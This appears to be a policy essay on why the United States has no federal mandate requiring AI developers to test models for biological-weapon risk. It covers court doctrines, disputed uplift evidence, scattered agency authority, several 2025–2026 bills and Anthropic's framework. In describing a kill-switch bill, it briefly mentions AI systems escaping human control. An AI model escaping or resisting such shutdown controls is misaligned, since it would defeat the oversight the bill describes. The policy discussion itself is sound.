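An agency that reads an old statute creatively is more likely to lose in court than it was a few years ago. Under the Chevron doctrine, which dates from 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive and must respect any discretion Congress has given it.

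Another obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which Legion LegalTech invoked against the June order. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the text. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a national eviction ban that the CDC had imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The CDC had relied on a law about stopping the spread of disease, which gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the justices doubted that Congress had meant it to cover landlords. In 2022 the Court used the doctrine by name against a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal.

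If HHS relied on the same disease law to make developers test whether their chatbots help users with pathogens, the developers would cite the eviction case, and the judge would not have to defer to HHS. Testing has a closer connection to disease than evictions do, but the money involved would also count against the rule. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) estimates that the largest technology companies will spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. A court would probably apply the major questions doctrine to any rule that could delay the products this spending supports. A rule limited to design tools trained on virus sequences might avoid the doctrine because it would cost far less, but HHS would still need a statute that covered software.

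Export law gives officials more freedom because Congress exempted most of Commerce's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce had no authority at all, as Legion LegalTech did, but it has fewer other grounds to sue. This may be one reason officials chose export law in June.

The main problem with blaming the courts is the timing. President Biden signed his 2023 order, which asked developers only for reports, eight months before *Loper Bright*. The diffusion rule, an ambitious use of export law, came out more than six months after that decision. No agency has proposed a rule on biological models and then lost in court. Government lawyers may have privately advised against trying, but there is no public evidence of it.

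Neither doctrine prevents Congress from acting. Rasser concludes that if the courts apply the major questions doctrine to AI, clear authorization from Congress will be the only durable basis for federal review of models.

### Disputed evidence

Officials who considered a mandate in 2024 or 2025 had conflicting evidence about whether AI helped people make biological weapons. The early paper exercises had found little benefit, while the companies' warnings were becoming more serious. In February 2025, according to CSIS, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In an Anthropic trial on planning and acquiring a biological weapon, one employee using Claude scored 91%, above the 80% that the company treated as a substantial increase in risk, but the average score was below 80%. The randomised laboratory trial that summer found no significant difference between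 novices with and without AI.

The federal government has sometimes regulated despite uncertainty about risks. The Atomic Energy Act required licences for civilian reactors in 1954, before the country had a commercial nuclear power station. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in 1973, while manufacturers still disputed the evidence of harm. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of injury. For new medicines, the burden of proof is on drug companies, which must show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it.

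But the closest precedent in biology supports the sceptics. In the 1970s, scientists feared that moving genes between organisms might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976 for laboratories that took its money. Members of Congress introduced bills to cover private laboratories too, but none passed, partly because the danger seemed smaller as scientists learned more. The guidelines remained a funding condition and left private work largely to voluntary compliance, much like the research policy of July 2026.

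Disasters seem to explain past mandates better than the quality of the evidence does. Congress required safety checks on new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The select agent laws followed a fraudulent purchase of plague bacteria and then the anthrax letters. Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to an AI model. Mandates can come without a disaster, as reactor licensing and the lead rule did, but a bill's sponsors then have to persuade colleagues to impose costs now to prevent something that may never happen.

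Doubts about uplift are also a better argument against banning models than against testing them, because a testing requirement would produce some of the missing evidence.

### What the two administrations preferred

The Biden administration took biological risk seriously enough to set a separate reporting threshold for models trained on biological data, but it went no further than reporting requirements, export rules and voluntary testing agreements. The Trump administration then dropped the reporting requirement and the diffusion rule. FedScoop describes Trump as veering away from Biden's safety-centred approach. CSIS reports that Vice President J.D. Vance had urged scepticism when large technology companies asked for regulation, arguing that heavy rules crush start-ups while established firms can afford to comply.

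Trump's White House considered a stronger measure. Rasser recounts that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an executive order to create a security review before release. Hassett compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

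That order and the action against Anthropic ten days later both concerned cyberattacks. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had helped lead a more aggressive White House approach to regulating AI. Starting with hacking would be natural for a cyber official. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged agencies to evaluate models for biological risks, but CSIS notes that the administration also proposed cutting the budgets of NIST and its AI testing centre, two of the bodies best placed to do that work.

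These preferences explain a lot about the second administration, which had little interest in a broad domestic duty, but less about the first, which was worried about the danger. The first probably asked only for information because the Defense Production Act let Biden demand reports but not safeguards.

### No agency in charge

The Federation of American Scientists argues that the United States "still lacks clear, accountable oversight for biological risks". Expertise is scattered across agencies. HHS and the Agriculture Department have the pathogen specialists and inspectors, the Energy Department has national laboratories and experience of classified testing, and Commerce has the export controls and the main centre for testing AI. The White House writes the policies on research and DNA screening but has no inspectors of its own. Senator Kaine's office says in *Kaine and Budd Introduce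 Bill to Boost Safety and Security* that the government has also reorganised key biosecurity offices within Homeland Security, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Council.

Commerce comes closest to having both kinds of expertise. Its standards agency, NIST, houses the AI testing centre. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST also looks for ways to reduce the risks of AI biological design tools as part of its work on DNA screening. CSIS wanted the centre to test the most advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from TRAINS, an interagency taskforce on AI and national security.

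But Commerce has no statutory duty to run those tests and no power to demand a model for testing before its release in the United States. It also has little money for them. Rasser puts the centre's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million and cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

When responsibility is divided like this, each department can reasonably assume that another is responsible for the problem. But agencies have overcome such divisions before. HHS and Agriculture have jointly run the Select Agent Program for more than two decades, and in 2024 Biden made Homeland Security responsible for assessing chemical and biological threats from AI. In June 2026 Commerce acted without waiting for any other agency's approval. A president can put one agency in charge of testing, as Biden partly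 did, but only Congress can give that agency the power to compel developers.

Rasser treats testing models and restricting them as separate problems. If an agency can test models but cannot act on the results, officials will use emergency powers that are poorly suited to the task. An agency that can restrict models but cannot test them well may base its orders on claims that nobody has checked.

### The bills in Congress

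Congress had many proposals. The most demanding was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Publishing an open-weight model would count as a release.

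The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. It also never names biological weapons. The tests would cover the risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the government might weaponise a model. That could easily include biology, but the Energy Department would decide how much attention to give biology. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action as of June 2026.

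The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, would deal with emergencies. Congressman Lieu's office announced it on 23 July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* dated 13 July would require companies earning at least $500 million a year from very expensive AI systems to be able to slow them down, cut off users or shut them down completely. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

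The draft was mainly about AI systems that escape human control. The secretary would have to consider biological capabilities when deciding which companies to cover, but could issue a shutdown order only after an incident. One type of incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to start an outbreak, officials might take weeks to connect the deaths to the model, and shutting down the model would not stop the disease. A company also could not switch off copies of an open-weight model that others had downloaded.

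In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes giving help with a biological weapon when that help is not publicly available. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as California already requires, and penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The draft would also let Commerce write rules on the thresholds and methods that developers use to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. If Commerce used that power, companies could no longer decide entirely for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

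Two Senate bills from 2026 are much milder, and neither would require a developer to test anything. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952), introduced in February with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would give the AI testing centre a permanent basis in law. The centre would study safeguards against the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363), which Senators Tim Kaine and Ted Budd introduced in April, would order an intelligence assessment of the risks of engineering biology, a review of the existing powers and a proposal to modernise them. The bill went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

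### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) asked for stronger duties than most of these bills contain. Its June framework would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, the first of which is biological weapons. They would also have to publish the results when releasing a significantly more capable model, and report their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports and publish its own assessment.

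Anthropic was less definite about how to stop a dangerous release. It suggested options including fines for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, a ban on further releases until the company corrected a violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the agency might have to sue before using them. It might also have to act only on the findings of the developer or the outside evaluator, rather than on its own assessment of the risk.

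Those limits would protect companies from another order like the one in June. They would also rely heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist and that companies might shop around for a lenient assessor. It suggests measures such as official ratings and random assignment.

The company already does much of what it proposes and would gain if its rivals had to do the same. That is a reason to examine the thresholds carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

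| Test for a mandate | AI Risk Evaluation Act | AI Kill Switch Act (July draft) | Great American AI Act (June draft) | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI model itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binds private developers without federal money or exports | Yes | Yes, above the revenue threshold | Yes | Yes, above the size thresholds |
| Takes effect because of a model's biological capability | No: it depends on computing power | No: it depends on cost and revenue | Partly: computing power decides who is covered, but the risk assessment includes biology | Partly: size decides who is covered, but biological tests are compulsory |
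| Requires testing or safeguards before a model's release | Yes: federal testing, without a pass mark | Partly: a means of shutting the system down, but no biological test | Partly: a published assessment, under the developer's own framework | Mostly: tests and published results, with optional powers to block releases |
| Gives a named agency enforcement powers with penalties | Partly: heavy fines and a testing role for Energy, but no named enforcer | Yes: Homeland Security | Yes: the Justice Department, with rules from Commerce | Partly: it leaves the agency unnamed |

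All four proposals would still not cover the start-up from the earlier example, which trained its biological design tool with 2 × 10^24 operations. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less computation in future and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. Such a threshold may already make sense for specialised biological models.

By mid-November none of these bills had become law. The dispute over state laws seems a more likely obstacle than partisanship, because every bill had sponsors from both parties. The Great American AI Act draft combined new federal duties with a section on preempting state regulation of model development. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress adopts rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, while other technology companies want a single national standard. Someone who supports the draft's safety rules could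 therefore still oppose it because of preemption.

Congress's inaction is the most direct cause of the gap, but saying so partly restates the question. The fight over state laws, the lack of a disaster and the disputed evidence all help explain why Congress has not acted. The Congressional Research Service lists leaving the matter to the executive branch as one of Congress's options, and Congress has largely done that so far.

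### The case against a mandate

Some people would say that the lack of a mandate is not a failure, mainly because knowledge has never been the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Someone also has to grow the organism, keep it alive and get it to infect people. CSIS gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had millions of dollars and technically trained members but failed in its attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the 1990s. The American weapons programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people. Opponents of a mandate can also point to the randomised trial's null result.

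If laboratory work is the real barrier, the law should concentrate on materials, equipment and laboratories. Screening DNA orders works regardless of where a buyer got the idea, whereas a mandate on American developers would not cover Chinese open-weight models or library books.

A mandate might also do harm. No agreed test measures how much a model helps in a real laboratory, so officials would have to choose an imperfect one and might keep it long after models had changed. Passing that test could give companies and the public false confidence. Filters strict enough to satisfy a cautious regulator would block questions from vaccine researchers, and a university team might stop publishing a useful tool because it could not afford the paperwork. Large developers already test for biological risks without a federal order, and three states have passed laws about their safety frameworks, so on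 this view a federal duty would add little safety while considerably hindering science.

Supporters of a mandate reply that laboratory work is getting easier. CSIS cites two scientists in Canada who recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, buying much of the DNA from a commercial supplier. They were experts with a proper laboratory, so their success is weak evidence about novices, but it shows that a small skilled team can now do work that once seemed to need far greater resources. Such a team is also the kind of user a design tool could help most. The novice trial also does not rule out a substantial benefit.

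The record does not show that officials deliberately left AI models alone because they preferred to control physical materials. If they had, they would have had every reason to press Congress for universal DNA screening first, because privately funded buyers can still avoid it. The lists of controlled agents also leave gaps. CSIS counts only about 150 unique items on the select agent and export-control lists combined, and new AI designs may match none of them.

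CSIS rejects choosing between safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA synthesis. It calls them "two critical choke points" and argues that no single measure is enough. Having both matters more because neither works perfectly.

Opponents' further objection, competition with China, is weaker than it sounds. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Chinese developers kept improving quickly. These reviews also control political content and are not a model for biological testing, but they are evidence that an industry can grow fast while the government checks products before release.

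There is a strong case against requiring a licence for every biological model. The requirement would burden thousands of scientists, most of whose tools pose little danger, and regulators do not yet know how to identify the dangerous ones. The case is much weaker against requiring the largest developers to test for biological risks and let an outside evaluator check the results. These companies already run such tests, so the additional cost would be modest, and officials would learn about a dangerous model before its release even if they could not yet agree on a pass mark.
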